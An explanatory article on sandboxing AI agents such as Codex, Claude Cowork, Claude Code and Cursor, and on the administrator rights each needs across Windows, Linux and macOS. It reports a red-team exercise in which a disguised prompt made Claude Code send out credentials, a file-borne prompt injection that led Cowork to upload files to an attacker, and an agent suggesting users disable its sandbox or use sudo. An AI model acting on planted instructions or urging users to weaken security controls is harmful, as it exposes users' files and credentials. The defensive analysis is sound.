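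Cedarville University's *ChatGPT-Sandbox Installation* (2026) describes a way to install the sandbox without a technician at each desk. The university's users lack the rights to install it themselves, so in September the IT staff added it to their software portal as a separate item. A user who has already installed ChatGPT and become stuck opens the portal, searches for "ChatGPT Sandbox Installation" and clicks Install. When the installation finishes, the user closes any open copies of ChatGPT and starts it again.

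The university decides which program receives administrator rights, and the user decides whether to install it. The user never learns an administrator's password or gains general rights over the computer. This works well for organizations that already have such a portal, though their IT staff may have to repeat the work if a later version of Codex requires a new setup.

Starting Codex itself as an administrator is a poor alternative, because it gives the agent the rights that the sandbox was supposed to withhold. OpenAI describes this as the way to let Codex run commands with elevated permissions.

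### Locking the policy

An organization that has set up the elevated sandbox may also want to stop users from switching to the weaker one. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a file called requirements.toml, in which administrators set limits that users can't override. If a user's choice conflicts with the file, Codex changes it to a permitted value and notifies the user.

An administrator can exclude the unelevated sandbox by setting allowed_sandbox_implementations to only "elevated". OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* did not include this setting in its list of requirements in April 2026, but a September 17 OpenAI code change that Navigara reproduces shows that the setting exists and covers both the elevated and unelevated sandboxes.

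With this policy, Codex should fail closed when setup fails, instead of falling back to a weaker sandbox. If Maya selects the unelevated sandbox, Codex has to return her to the elevated one, and if Windows blocks that, the agent's sandboxed commands can't run.

This setting controls which Windows sandbox Codex uses but not whether it uses one, so Maya might still be able to select Full Access and let the agent run unprotected. The administrator therefore also needs to restrict the allowed_sandbox_modes setting to "read-only" and "workspace-write". An example from OpenAI does this and also prohibits the approval policy "never", under which Codex doesn't ask the user before acting. However, an organization that wants to fail closed completely might prefer to require "never", because when Full Access is unavailable, that policy stops Codex from asking the user to let a blocked command run outside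 the sandbox.

Organizations can place the file on each Windows computer, in a folder under ProgramData, or have Codex fetch it from OpenAI when someone signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. Codex saves a signed copy of the downloaded rules and uses it until it expires. According to OpenAI, Codex continues without those rules if it has no valid copy and the download fails. A network fault can therefore disable a policy meant to make the sandbox fail closed, and Codex may accept the unelevated sandbox again. A local file avoids this, because Codex uses it to fill in any settings that the downloaded rules don't provide.

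The lock also doesn't cover Microsoft's execution containers, a newer option. According to Navigara, OpenAI deliberately left them out of allowed_sandbox_implementations when it let users select them in September. An administrator who permits only "elevated" has therefore not ruled them out, and needs to decide separately whether their protection is acceptable. A user who explicitly selects them gets no automatic fallback if they are unavailable.

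## Anthropic's Claude Cowork on Windows: no administrator approval, no agent

Codex can switch to a weaker sandbox when no administrator approves its full one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has no such fallback. Without an administrator's approval, people on Windows can install the Claude Desktop app and chat with Claude, but they can't use Cowork.

Because of who uses Cowork, Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's judgment. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork's use is not software development. People ask it, for example, to reconcile a quarter's spending or turn a folder of contracts into a list of renewals. Anthropic didn't think an accountant should have to judge a shell command that finds and deletes files. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*,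 users of Claude Code, who are mostly developers, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

### Two environments on one computer

That boundary is a Linux virtual machine, and at first the whole agent ran inside it. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Some tools also had to reach programs on the real computer, such as databases. Anthropic therefore moved those tools out of the virtual machine, along with the agent loop, which passes requests to the model and carries out the actions it returns.

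According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent loop runs as an ordinary program on Windows. It handles the conversation, reads and writes files in folders the user has connected, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers, which are programs that link Claude to other software. Claude Desktop's own code checks whether each of these actions is allowed. The virtual machine runs shell commands and any code Claude writes, and it filters its own network traffic. Windows isolates the virtual machine with Hyper-V, its built-in virtualization software.

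Suppose Maya's colleague Daniel, an accountant, connects a folder of invoices and asks for a table of totals. The app checks that the invoices are in the connected folder, and Claude then opens them through the agent loop. If Claude writes a Python program to add up the amounts, the program runs in the virtual machine, where it can access the invoices but not Daniel's other documents.

Daniel doesn't need Python on his own computer for this. Felix Rieseberg of the Cowork team told the technology podcast Latent Space that the virtual machine is a safety boundary and also lets Claude do more, because Claude can install tools and run scripts there without constant approval.

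Cowork can also run on Anthropic's servers. Since October 6, 2026, all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run there, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, and subscribers can't switch back. The local virtual machine now matters mainly to organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans, which can still run Cowork on their employees' computers.

### What the virtual machine protects

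Cowork's virtual machine restricts what code can read much more tightly than Codex's Windows sandbox does. Code inside it can read only the connected folders and a folder of Claude's own settings. The user's stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Even if Claude's code gained root access inside it, two of the six isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists would still work, because software outside the virtual machine's kernel enforces them.

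In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, little marked them as malicious. In Cowork, code in the virtual machine could not have found those credentials unless the employee had connected the folder that held them.

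The virtual machine gives much less protection to the files that Daniel connects, because Claude has to be able to use them. Someone outside Anthropic reported an attack in which a malicious file in a connected folder contained instructions for Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic has since made the virtual machine reject requests that use someone else's credentials for that service.

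The sandbox also doesn't restrict what Claude does outside it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, local MCP servers have the same permissions as any other program the user runs, and there is no sandbox when Claude clicks and types directly on the user's screen. Network limits don't apply to Claude's web search or to MCP servers. So an instruction planted in an e-mail could still lead Claude to misuse a tool that Daniel had given it.

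Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine also made the design somewhat weaker. The checks on Claude's file tools now depend on ordinary program code running under Daniel's account, an arrangement that Pirch and colleagues successfully attacked in other agents. Anthropic considers the loss minimal because the virtual machine still confines any code Claude runs. That is a fair argument about code, but a bug in the app's checks could now expose files that the original design would have kept from Claude.

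### What an administrator has to approve

An administrator has to make two changes to Windows before Cowork can run. The first is to turn on Virtual Machine Platform, an optional Windows feature, and restart the computer. The second is to install Claude Desktop from a package in Microsoft's MSIX format, which registers a background service to run Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* calls this service the Claude VM Service.

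Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop for Windows* explains that Windows registers this service only if the installation has administrator rights. If Daniel declines the UAC prompt, the installer displays a message that full features require administrator access, then closes. If he can't get approval, the installer offers to install Claude without Cowork. The MSIX package has no such option and either installs with the service or fails with an error.

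Even after someone has installed the package for him, Daniel can be blocked if the Windows feature isn't enabled. Anthropic's checklist for government customers says that users without the feature see a card reading "Additional setup needed". The card's Enable button tries to run a command as an administrator, which a standard user cannot approve.

Some computers need further changes. The checklist requires hardware virtualization, which someone may have to turn on in the computer's firmware, and about 20 gigabytes of free disk space. If an organization's policy controls which accounts may log on as services, that policy must include the Windows group for virtual machines. A central policy can therefore block Cowork even after an administrator has approved everything else, as it can block Codex's sandbox accounts. Cowork also may not run on a virtual desktop, which is already a virtual machine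 and can start a second one only if the company hosting it allows this.

An organization can spare its staff the prompts by using its management software to install the package for the whole computer, which lets standard users use it too. But the usual method, uploading the package to Intune (Microsoft's device management service) as an ordinary company app, makes Intune install it separately for each user, and the installation fails for anyone without administrator rights. Anthropic tells IT staff to have Intune run a script instead.

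Once installed, Cowork is less strict. If the virtual machine fails to start, Claude can still use its file and web tools, but shell commands and code fail with the message "workspace unavailable" rather than running directly on Windows.

### How the request reaches IT staff

Two universities have published instructions for people who have installed Claude but find that Cowork doesn't work. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork* (2026), a help page from August, tells users who see an error about missing services to turn on Virtual Machine Platform and restart. Chat works normally in the meantime. The page tells users who are asked for an administrator password they don't have to contact the IT Service Desk, whose staff will turn on the feature for them.

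UT Dallas' *Claude Cowork Setup* gives similar steps, with screenshots, but no advice for people without an administrator password. It probably suits those who manage their own computers. A standard user who follows it will get stuck at the prompt and have to work out whom to ask.

IT departments in turn depend on their own deployment tools. In *Anthropic Claude for Desktop MSIX App*, Kumar (2026) asked Patch My PC, which makes software for deploying and updating Windows programs, to support Claude's MSIX package, and quoted the administrator requirement. The request has drawn 421 votes. The company replied in April that it didn't yet support MSIX packages but planned to. The votes suggest that many IT departments wanted to install Claude centrally and lacked a convenient way to do it, though they don't show how many employees were waiting for Cowork.

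### A flaw in the service that runs the sandbox

On May 13, 2026, the public database of software vulnerabilities added CVE-2026-44470, a flaw in the Cowork service. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail*, in versions of Claude Desktop for Windows before 1.3834.0, the service ran as SYSTEM and created files in a folder that ordinary users could change, without first checking the folder properly. A person or program without administrator rights could exploit this to gain more rights on the computer. Version 1.3834.0 fixed the flaw.

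GitHub, which assigned the entry its number, rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10, or high, on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard scale. An attacker already had to be able to run a program on the computer, but didn't need anyone else to click on anything. MITRE's *Claude Desktop* (2026), the official record, includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On the day of publication, CISA listed no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total.

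Code that Claude wrote in Cowork would normally have had to escape the virtual machine before it could exploit the flaw. Other programs running under Daniel's account, such as malware or another company's manipulated agent running without a sandbox, could have exploited it directly. Installing a control for one agent had therefore given other programs on the computer a possible route to higher rights.

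The fault was in the service Anthropic had built, not in Hyper-V. Anthropic found the same pattern in other incidents, including the uploads to an attacker's account. Established components such as hypervisors held up, while Anthropic's own software around them failed.

### What a narrower service would have changed

Microsoft lets developers run a service in an MSIX package as SYSTEM or under one of two accounts with far fewer rights, local service and network service. Under either of those two, the same mistake would have let an attacker create files in fewer places, and the files would have belonged to a much weaker account.

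Running the whole service this way may not be practical, because controlling virtual machines on Windows requires high privileges. But Anthropic could have given the file work to a separate, less privileged process, or had the service use Daniel's own rights whenever it wrote to a folder he could change. Then Windows would have refused anything Daniel couldn't have done himself. Keeping the files in a folder that ordinary users can't change would also have helped. OpenAI did something similar with Codex's command runner.

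These changes would have reduced the damage from a mistake after the installation, but Daniel would still have faced the UAC prompt, because Windows would have required an administrator to install the service.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic has done. According to NIST, the service both ran as SYSTEM and lacked the check before version 1.3834.0, so the fix may have changed the account or only added the check. Anthropic's installation guides name the service but not the account it uses. An IT department can find the account on one of its own computers, in the "Log On As" column of the Windows Services window. Until it does, it should assume that the service still runs as SYSTEM.

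### The price of standing privilege

Codex's elevated setup and Cowork's service both begin with an administrator's approval, but a mistake in the privileged code would give an attacker more chances against Cowork's service. Suppose both programs trusted a folder that ordinary programs could change. An attacker could exploit Codex's setup program only while it was running with administrator rights. That might happen once, or a few times if updates required a new setup, so the attacker would have to be on the computer beforehand and wait. The attacker could try to exploit Cowork's service whenever it was running, and try again after a failure.

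The two companies would also have to fix the mistake differently. OpenAI could correct the setup program before the next person used it. Computers that had already completed setup would be safe unless the old program had left something dangerous behind, such as a folder with the wrong permissions. Anthropic would have to update every computer with the service on it. By default, Claude Desktop checks for updates about every four hours and applies them automatically. An organization that has turned this off, perhaps because its computers have no internet connection, remains exposed until it distributes the fix itself.

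Standing privilege is easier to justify for people who use what it provides. Daniel gets a separate kernel and a strict limit on which files Claude's code can read, and would probably accept a background service in exchange. But someone who installs the package only to chat with Claude gets the same service, and it seems that a Pro subscriber whose new Cowork tasks all run on Anthropic's servers does too. The technology site Neowin reports that users unhappy with the virtual machine's memory use have asked for Claude to work properly without it, and the principle of least privilege supports their request.

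The virtual machine also makes security teams' work harder, because companies' intrusion-detection software can't monitor activity inside it from Windows. Anthropic now lets organizations run that software within the virtual machine, but the feature is still in beta.

### The case for refusing to run

Refusing to run without the virtual machine suits Cowork's users better than a weaker fallback would. A fallback would have to run Claude's code directly on Windows or ask Daniel to approve commands he can't read. Refusal is also easier to understand, because Daniel can see that he has Chat but not Cowork, whereas a Codex user may not realize what the weaker sandbox leaves out.

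Refusal leaves people without a tool that their colleagues have, and the main way around this is now to run Cowork on Anthropic's servers. When Cowork came to the web in July 2026, Anthropic pointed out that people who couldn't install a desktop app could now use it. Anthropic administers those servers, so nobody has to change Daniel's laptop. But Anthropic then processes his files on its own computers, and Cowork can reach folders on his laptop only through the desktop app. On Enterprise plans the web version is off until the organization turns it on, so an employee there who can't get an administrator's approval may have no access to Cowork at all.

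Claude Code is another way around the refusal, and a riskier one for someone like Daniel. It runs in the same desktop app without the virtual machine, and Anthropic recommends it to subscribers who want new tasks to stay on their own computers. It has its own sandboxing on some systems but relies more on users to judge what the agent is about to do. An organization that rejects Cowork because of its privileged service should also decide whether its office staff may use Claude Code.

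## Linux sandboxes that depend on what the system administrator has allowed

On Linux, an ordinary account can build a sandbox that limits an agent's access to files and the network, which OpenAI could not do on Windows without creating new accounts. Claude Code and some other agents build this sandbox with a small program called bubblewrap. Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, but an administrator usually has to install it, and the system has to permit the kernel feature it relies on. Whether a developer can sandbox an agent may therefore depend on choices an administrator made without considering AI agents.

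### How bubblewrap builds a sandbox

A *user namespace* is a kernel feature that gives an ordinary process a private view of the system in which it can act as root. When Claude Code runs a sandboxed command on Linux, it starts bubblewrap, which creates a new user namespace and has root's powers inside it. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls this root access "a fictitious state", because the kernel still checks access to the real system against the real user's permissions. An ordinary user's sandboxed commands therefore can't read another user's private files or change the computer's firewall.

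But the fictitious root can rearrange its own surroundings, which is enough to build a sandbox. According to bubblewrap's README, the program creates an empty file system, then adds only the folders named in its command line, and can make each of them read-only. It can also hide all processes outside the sandbox and replace the network with one that has only a loopback device, so programs in the sandbox can reach each other but nothing else. Finally, it prevents programs such as sudo from gaining extra rights and starts the command.

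Bubblewrap has no security policy of its own. According to its README, the level of protection depends entirely on the options the calling program passes to it. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read nearly the whole disk but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

Claude Code's network limit resembles the one in OpenAI's first Windows prototype. Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox and gives commands the proxy's address in environment variables. But on Linux, a program that ignores these variables has no other route out, because its network contains only the loopback device. The proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so malicious code may still be able to reach a forbidden host through a permitted one.

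Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file tools, local MCP servers and some helper programs run outside it, either with the user's full access or under Claude Code's permission rules.

### Where an administrator comes in

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide *Sandboxing* gives the Ubuntu installation command as `sudo apt-get install bubblewrap socat`. Socat relays traffic to the proxy, and sudo runs the command as root. Someone without sudo could compile bubblewrap from source and keep it in their home folder, but this doesn't help if the system doesn't let ordinary users create a working namespace.

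Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* describes two settings that control whether ordinary users can create user namespaces. If an administrator sets either one to zero, they can't, and bubblewrap stops working. Debian leaves namespaces available by default and calls the choice "a trade-off between different security risks". Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, restricts them more.

### Why Ubuntu restricts user namespaces

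Some kernel code, such as the code for mounting file systems, normally serves only root, but a process that is root in its own user namespace can call much of it. Loutfi (2023), writing for Ubuntu's maker Canonical, explains in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* that even bug-free user namespaces could still be dangerous, because they let an ordinary user try to exploit bugs in this code. A successful exploit can give the attacker real root access. Loutfi cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed user namespaces.

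Ubuntu and Debian already had a switch that turned off user namespaces for everyone, but using it broke desktop environments, container tools and Flatpak, a system for installing apps. Ubuntu therefore restricted user namespaces with AppArmor, a Linux security system that applies a *profile*, or file of rules, to a particular program. On Ubuntu 24.04, a program can use a namespace's root powers only if its profile allows it.

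Loutfi gives the profile for Google Chrome as an example. It applies to the program at /opt/google/chrome/chrome, lets it do everything it could do before, and adds the line `userns,` to permit user namespaces. Only an administrator can add such a profile. A program has no exception if it has no profile, or if it is in a different folder from the one the profile names. So a copy of bubblewrap in Maya's home folder might fail even if an administrator has made an exception for the installed copy.

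Ubuntu's developers wrote profiles for browsers, code editors and many other programs, but deliberately left out bubblewrap. Garcia writes in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that bubblewrap comes with Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and can start any program in a new user namespace. Malware could start itself through bubblewrap to attack the kernel, so exempting bubblewrap would effectively exempt every program.

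### Two safety measures in conflict

The restriction protects the kernel, which every account and every other control on the computer depends on. Coding agents are another reason to have the restriction, since they may run unreviewed code from strangers.

But the restriction also disables sandboxes that programs use to protect their users. Martin Pitt, who was testing the server administration tool Cockpit on Ubuntu 24.04, objected under Garcia's report that the new default had broken one of Cockpit's programs. That program used a user namespace to isolate a web server and browser, which Pitt called "absolutely crucial for its security". An Ubuntu developer replied that the breakage was intended and that Cockpit could have a profile.

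The restriction can also be bypassed, and the security company Qualys found three ways to do it. One is to use a program that already has an exception and can run other programs, such as the busybox shell that comes with Ubuntu. Ubuntu's developers don't regard these bypasses as vulnerabilities, because they give an attacker no more than most Linux distributions already allow. They argue that imperfect protection is better than none.

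The case for letting the agent's sandbox use namespaces seems stronger on a laptop with one user than on a computer that hundreds of people share. An unconfined agent can read Maya's files, which are probably the most valuable thing on the laptop, and send them to a stranger without exploiting the kernel. On the shared computer, a kernel exploit would expose every user, while the sandbox mainly protects the person who runs the agent, so an administrator there has better grounds for refusing.

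The size of the exception also matters. The broadest one turns the restriction off for the whole computer. Support staff for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, called this "the most reliable workaround right now" in the support forum thread *Linux*. In its May guide, Anthropic suggests a profile that lets bubblewrap use namespaces and otherwise leaves it unrestricted, and points out that the profile doesn't apply to the commands bubblewrap runs. But Ubuntu describes such unrestricted profiles as a trivial way around its protection if the exempted program can run arbitrary code, and bubblewrap is designed to run other programs.

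Ubuntu recommends a dedicated bubblewrap profile instead. Under this profile, operations that rely on namespaces lose higher privileges even if root started them, which keeps most of the benefit of the restriction. According to *Sandboxing*, the guide to the sandbox in Zed, another code editor with an agent, Ubuntu has included a bubblewrap profile by default since version 25.04. On an up-to-date system, Maya may therefore need an administrator only to install bubblewrap, or not at all.

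In *Since antigravity IDE 2.0, Agent can't use terminal*, a thread about Google's Antigravity editor, a Linux Mint user reports that the agent couldn't run commands and attributed the failure to its own sandbox. The agent suggested turning the sandbox off or using sudo to change the kernel setting for user namespaces. A frustrated user might well paste in the sudo command. A manipulated agent could make the same kind of suggestion to weaken the computer's security, and the user couldn't easily tell the difference.

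### Helpers that always start as root

Before most distributions allowed ordinary users to create namespaces, sandboxes often relied on *setuid* programs. Once an administrator marks a program file as setuid root, it runs with root's rights no matter who starts it, without a prompt or password. This is a standing privilege even though nothing runs in the background, because any program on the computer can start the setuid program at any time and pass it any options.

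The Chromium browser had a setuid helper that put a process in its own network and an empty folder. Its developers built a replacement based on user namespaces and said its advantage was that it needed no setuid program. Bubblewrap was also setuid on systems such as Debian 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, where the kernel did not let ordinary users create namespaces.

A mistake in a setuid root program can give root access to anyone with an account. Firejail, another Linux sandbox, is setuid root, and Gerstner (2022), in *firejail*, reported a flaw that let a local user become root. Firejail lets users join a sandbox that is already running. Debian's *CVE-2022-31214* explains that an attacker could build a fake sandbox that Firejail accepted as real. After joining it, the attacker controlled which files appeared where, but programs such as su and sudo could still gain root's rights. The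 attacker could take over the computer by changing which files those programs used.

Bubblewrap's developers criticized Firejail for combining its setuid program with many desktop features, such as knowledge of the sound system, because they thought a small setuid program would be much easier to audit. Anderson's panel made the same argument for a reference monitor small enough to test completely. Even so, *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) lists three vulnerabilities in the smaller bubblewrap, from 2016, 2020 and 2026, that mattered only where it was setuid root.

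In the 2026 case, a user could use a kernel debugging facility to attach to bubblewrap while it was setting up the sandbox. The user could then take control of bubblewrap's unprivileged part and make it send requests to the privileged part. McVittie, who maintains the Debian package, noted that most distributions were safe because they no longer installed bubblewrap as setuid.

A later flaw shows how much the extra rights matter. *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (McVittie, 2026) reports that it affected every earlier version, setuid or not. If an attacker controlled some of the files used to build the sandbox, a misleading link among them could make bubblewrap create files outside it. These files belonged to the user who had started bubblewrap, generally not root, so the flaw could have harmed that user but did not by itself give the attacker control of the computer.

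Bubblewrap 0.12.0, released in August 2026, no longer supports setuid. This removes a source of serious flaws, but ordinary users can no longer run bubblewrap on computers whose administrators have turned off user namespaces, because doing so required setuid.

Zed had already ruled out setuid bubblewrap, and it refuses to run a copy that is setuid root. Its developers explain that a setuid version would add no functionality they need, and that part of the text passed to a root program would be "model-influenced input". For example, an agent's requests for access to particular folders help determine bubblewrap's options. Someone who manipulated the agent could therefore influence what a setuid bubblewrap does as root.

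### What the agents do when the sandbox can't start

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it then can't start because a package is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code runs commands without it and, according to the May guide, shows a warning. The usual permission prompts still apply, so Maya has some protection, but she has to approve commands one at a time again.

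Maya can change this by setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code exit at startup if it can't use the sandbox. An organization can impose this setting on all its developers. It also has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, because otherwise Claude can retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Maya would normally have to approve the retry, but if she has a standing rule that permits the command, the retry runs without a prompt.

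Claude Code has no built-in sandbox for native Windows. Anthropic's May guide said one was planned, but in November 2026 its *Choose a sandbox environment* still described the sandbox as unsupported there. Claude Code therefore runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, or exits if `failIfUnavailable` is set. Anthropic directs Windows users to a container, a virtual machine or Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, where bubblewrap works as it does on Linux.

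When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor falls back to a weaker mode and shows the message quoted in the title of the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. An allowlist names the commands that the agent may run without asking. Cursor's staff said that users could still approve commands in this mode, "just without full sandbox isolation".

Without isolation, most of the protection is lost. An allowlist controls which commands start, but not what they do afterward. If Maya has allowed a command that runs her project's tests, and the agent has edited those tests, the command will run whatever the agent put in them. A sandbox would have kept the tests from accessing the rest of her files.

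The thread comes from macOS users, but Cursor has had similar trouble on Linux. *Terminal sandbox fails on first start in 2.5.26* describes an Ubuntu 24.04 computer on which Cursor showed a message that the sandbox could not start, then worked without it. Users who see such a message at least know that something is missing. But one of the macOS users stopped seeing the warning after restarting the terminal program, chose to run a command "in sandbox", and found that it had created a file outside the project. The user was unsure whether the sandbox was working at all.

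Zed may also run a command without its sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or fails, with a warning in the command's output. So Zed refuses to run a setuid sandbox because of what a flaw in it could do, but may then let the agent run with no sandbox. That is consistent if the main aim is to avoid making the computer less safe than it was before, but it is less helpful to someone who turned the sandbox on to be confident that the agent was inside it.

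### A research cluster without sudo

*Agent CLI*, a May 2026 bug report on Cursor's forum, comes from a user who wanted to use Cursor's sandbox but could not start it normally. The user worked on a shared computer cluster without permission to use sudo. AppArmor's restriction on user namespaces was on, and the sandbox failed when it tried to create one.

The restriction was only part of the cause, since bubblewrap could create a namespace in a test on the same computer and under the same account. Cursor uses its own helper program and supplies an AppArmor profile for it. Cursor's staff explained that the company had disabled the line in this profile that permits user namespaces, to keep the profile compatible with older versions of AppArmor. The helper therefore lacked the permission it needed on newer versions.

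Cursor made the mistake, but the user couldn't correct it because only root can change AppArmor profiles. Cursor's staff pointed to a corrected profile that the user could pass on to the cluster's administrators, but could give no date for an official fix. Without the administrators' help, the user could start the sandbox only through a workaround that bypassed AppArmor's restriction. The user later wrote that the administrators were "reluctant to change the apparmor profile", so people there were either running Cursor without its sandbox, which the user called "not ideal", or switching to Codex, whose sandbox worked better with bubblewrap.

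The thread doesn't give the administrators' reasons, but a good reason would be that Cursor's profile applies to a helper inside each user's home folder. Any program running under that user's account could replace the helper and receive the same exception. An exception for a program in a system folder is safer in this respect, since only root can replace the file.

Even so, the refusal didn't keep agents off the cluster. It protected the kernel from attacks through user namespaces, but at least one group's agents could still do anything their users could. If the administrators had known that people would keep running agents without a sandbox, they might have preferred to provide one, for example by approving only agents that use the system's copy of bubblewrap.

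### Landlock and seccomp

Two other kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, let an ordinary program restrict itself without first becoming root in a namespace. With Landlock, a program can give up access to files, network ports or certain kinds of communication with other processes. With seccomp, it can limit which *system calls* it makes, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file or start another process. The restrictions also apply to programs it starts afterward, and none of the restricted programs can lift them.

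The kernel can let any user use these features because they only take access away. They don't give an ordinary user even fictitious root access, so Ubuntu's objection to user namespaces largely doesn't apply to them.

Fixed restrictions are awkward for an agent because its needs change as it works. Installing a project's packages requires the internet, but running its tests may not, so a fixed rule that permits both steps can give the tests more access than they need. *Sandlock*, which Cong Wang and Yusheng Zheng presented in May 2026, tries to solve this by dividing the rules between the kernel and a *supervisor*, an ordinary program that monitors the sandboxed program.

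Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be set before a command runs, such as which folders the command may change. Landlock and seccomp then enforce these rules without the supervisor's help. If a decision depends on something known only while the command runs, such as the address it is trying to connect to, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it, or carry it out on the program's behalf. For Maya's project, the supervisor could detect that the tests had started and cut off network access from then on.

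Checking a request and then letting it proceed can be unsafe. A program might ask to connect to a permitted address, then use another thread to replace the address in memory after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel reads it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it can't enforce a rule without leaving a gap between the check and the action, it refuses the request.

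The supervisor can also hold back changes to files until the user accepts or discards them, and apply different limits to different stages of a task. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its result to a stage that has network access but can't open the original files. This limits what a manipulated stage can do, but if the first stage puts a secret in its result, the second can still send it out.

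### What Sandlock costs and what it can't enforce

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a trivial program, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. They also tested Redis, an in-memory database, and timed short network messages that passed through the supervisor.

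| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Redis response time that 99% of requests beat | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Typical network round trip, with Sandlock's supervisor involved | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis results are impressive, but they come from Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces with almost no overhead. The network test is a better measure of the supervisor's overhead, and its round trip took nearly three times as long. The extra 35 microseconds would hardly matter for an agent, since a single request to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, but they might matter for a program that exchanges many small messages.

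The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden host, and all ten came out as intended. This shows that the rules work in ordinary cases, but nobody played a determined attacker, so the checks are little evidence that Sandlock would stop one.

Some threats are outside Sandlock's scope. It relies on the computer's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can escape. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs that share a computer. Sandlock's memory limit counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls, which is good enough for a buggy program but not for one that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel. Sandlock can restrict which pages a command visits on an encrypted website only if the command trusts a certificate that lets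 Sandlock read the traffic. It also can't take back a message that a command has sent, though it can discard a file the command wrote.

Sandlock also relies on the agent program to call it, and doesn't limit commands that the program starts without it. The program can apply the fixed rules to itself as well, but the supervisor must stay outside it as a separate process. Users can also choose not to use Sandlock, so an employer that wanted to require it would need another control that users couldn't change.

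Sandlock is designed for people without administrator rights, but it still depends on what the administrator has allowed. Some of its checks on new commands require freezing other processes with the same debugging facility that caused bubblewrap's 2026 flaw. If an administrator has restricted that facility, Sandlock refuses the commands instead of skipping the checks. It also won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, where it would have to offer weaker protection. The research cluster in the Cursor report was running Linux 6.8, so its users would have needed an administrator to install a newer kernel before they could use Sandlock.

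## Controls the operating system already provides: Seatbelt, Microsoft Execution Containers and virtual machines

Sandlock needs no administrator because it relies on privileged code already in the Linux kernel. Apple and Microsoft can do the same on their own systems. They ship the privileged code, and an ordinary program only requests restrictions on a command it is about to run. As with Landlock, the request only removes access, so it needs no administrator's approval.

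Apple has long provided a sandbox called Seatbelt, which OpenAI uses for Codex on macOS. Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) for Windows in June 2026. Neither produces a setup prompt when everything it needs is already in place, but on Windows something is often missing.

### How a program confines its commands with Seatbelt

Suppose Maya runs a coding agent on a Mac, and the agent is about to run a Python script in her shop project. The agent's program first writes a *profile*, the text of the rules for that one command. MXC also uses Seatbelt on Macs, and *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), a tour of Microsoft's source code, shows how it builds a profile. The profile begins by denying everything. It then allows what nearly every command needs, such as starting processes and reading the system's libraries, and adds the folders that this command may read or change. Denials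 of particular folders come last, because Seatbelt follows the last rule that matches. Maya's script could therefore write anywhere in the project folder except, say, .git.

The agent's program then starts a copy of itself, called a child process. The child passes the profile to macOS through a function called sandbox_init before replacing itself with Python, so Python never runs without the limits. If macOS rejects the profile, the child reports an error and Python doesn't start. Codex uses sandbox-exec, a small program that comes with macOS, to do these steps.

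The limits also apply to every program that Python starts, and none of those programs can lift them. Unlike OpenAI's elevated setup on Windows, the sequence creates no accounts or firewall rules and doesn't change the permissions on Maya's folders, so she has nothing to clean up when she removes the agent.

The agent's own program runs outside the sandbox and has all of Maya's access. Seatbelt protects her only if that program writes a sensible profile and applies it to every command.

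Seatbelt also can't match a network rule to a host name. It can block a command's traffic, but an agent that should reach only a few websites needs a proxy to check the names. Anthropic's sandbox software uses one on macOS, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out when developers discussed MXC in October.

### The policy file in MXC

MXC is an open-source library that agent makers build into their products. The agent's program gives MXC a command and a policy, and MXC translates the policy into the rules of whichever sandbox, or *backend*, the program has chosen. The backend is Seatbelt on macOS and normally bubblewrap on Linux, while Windows has several backends.

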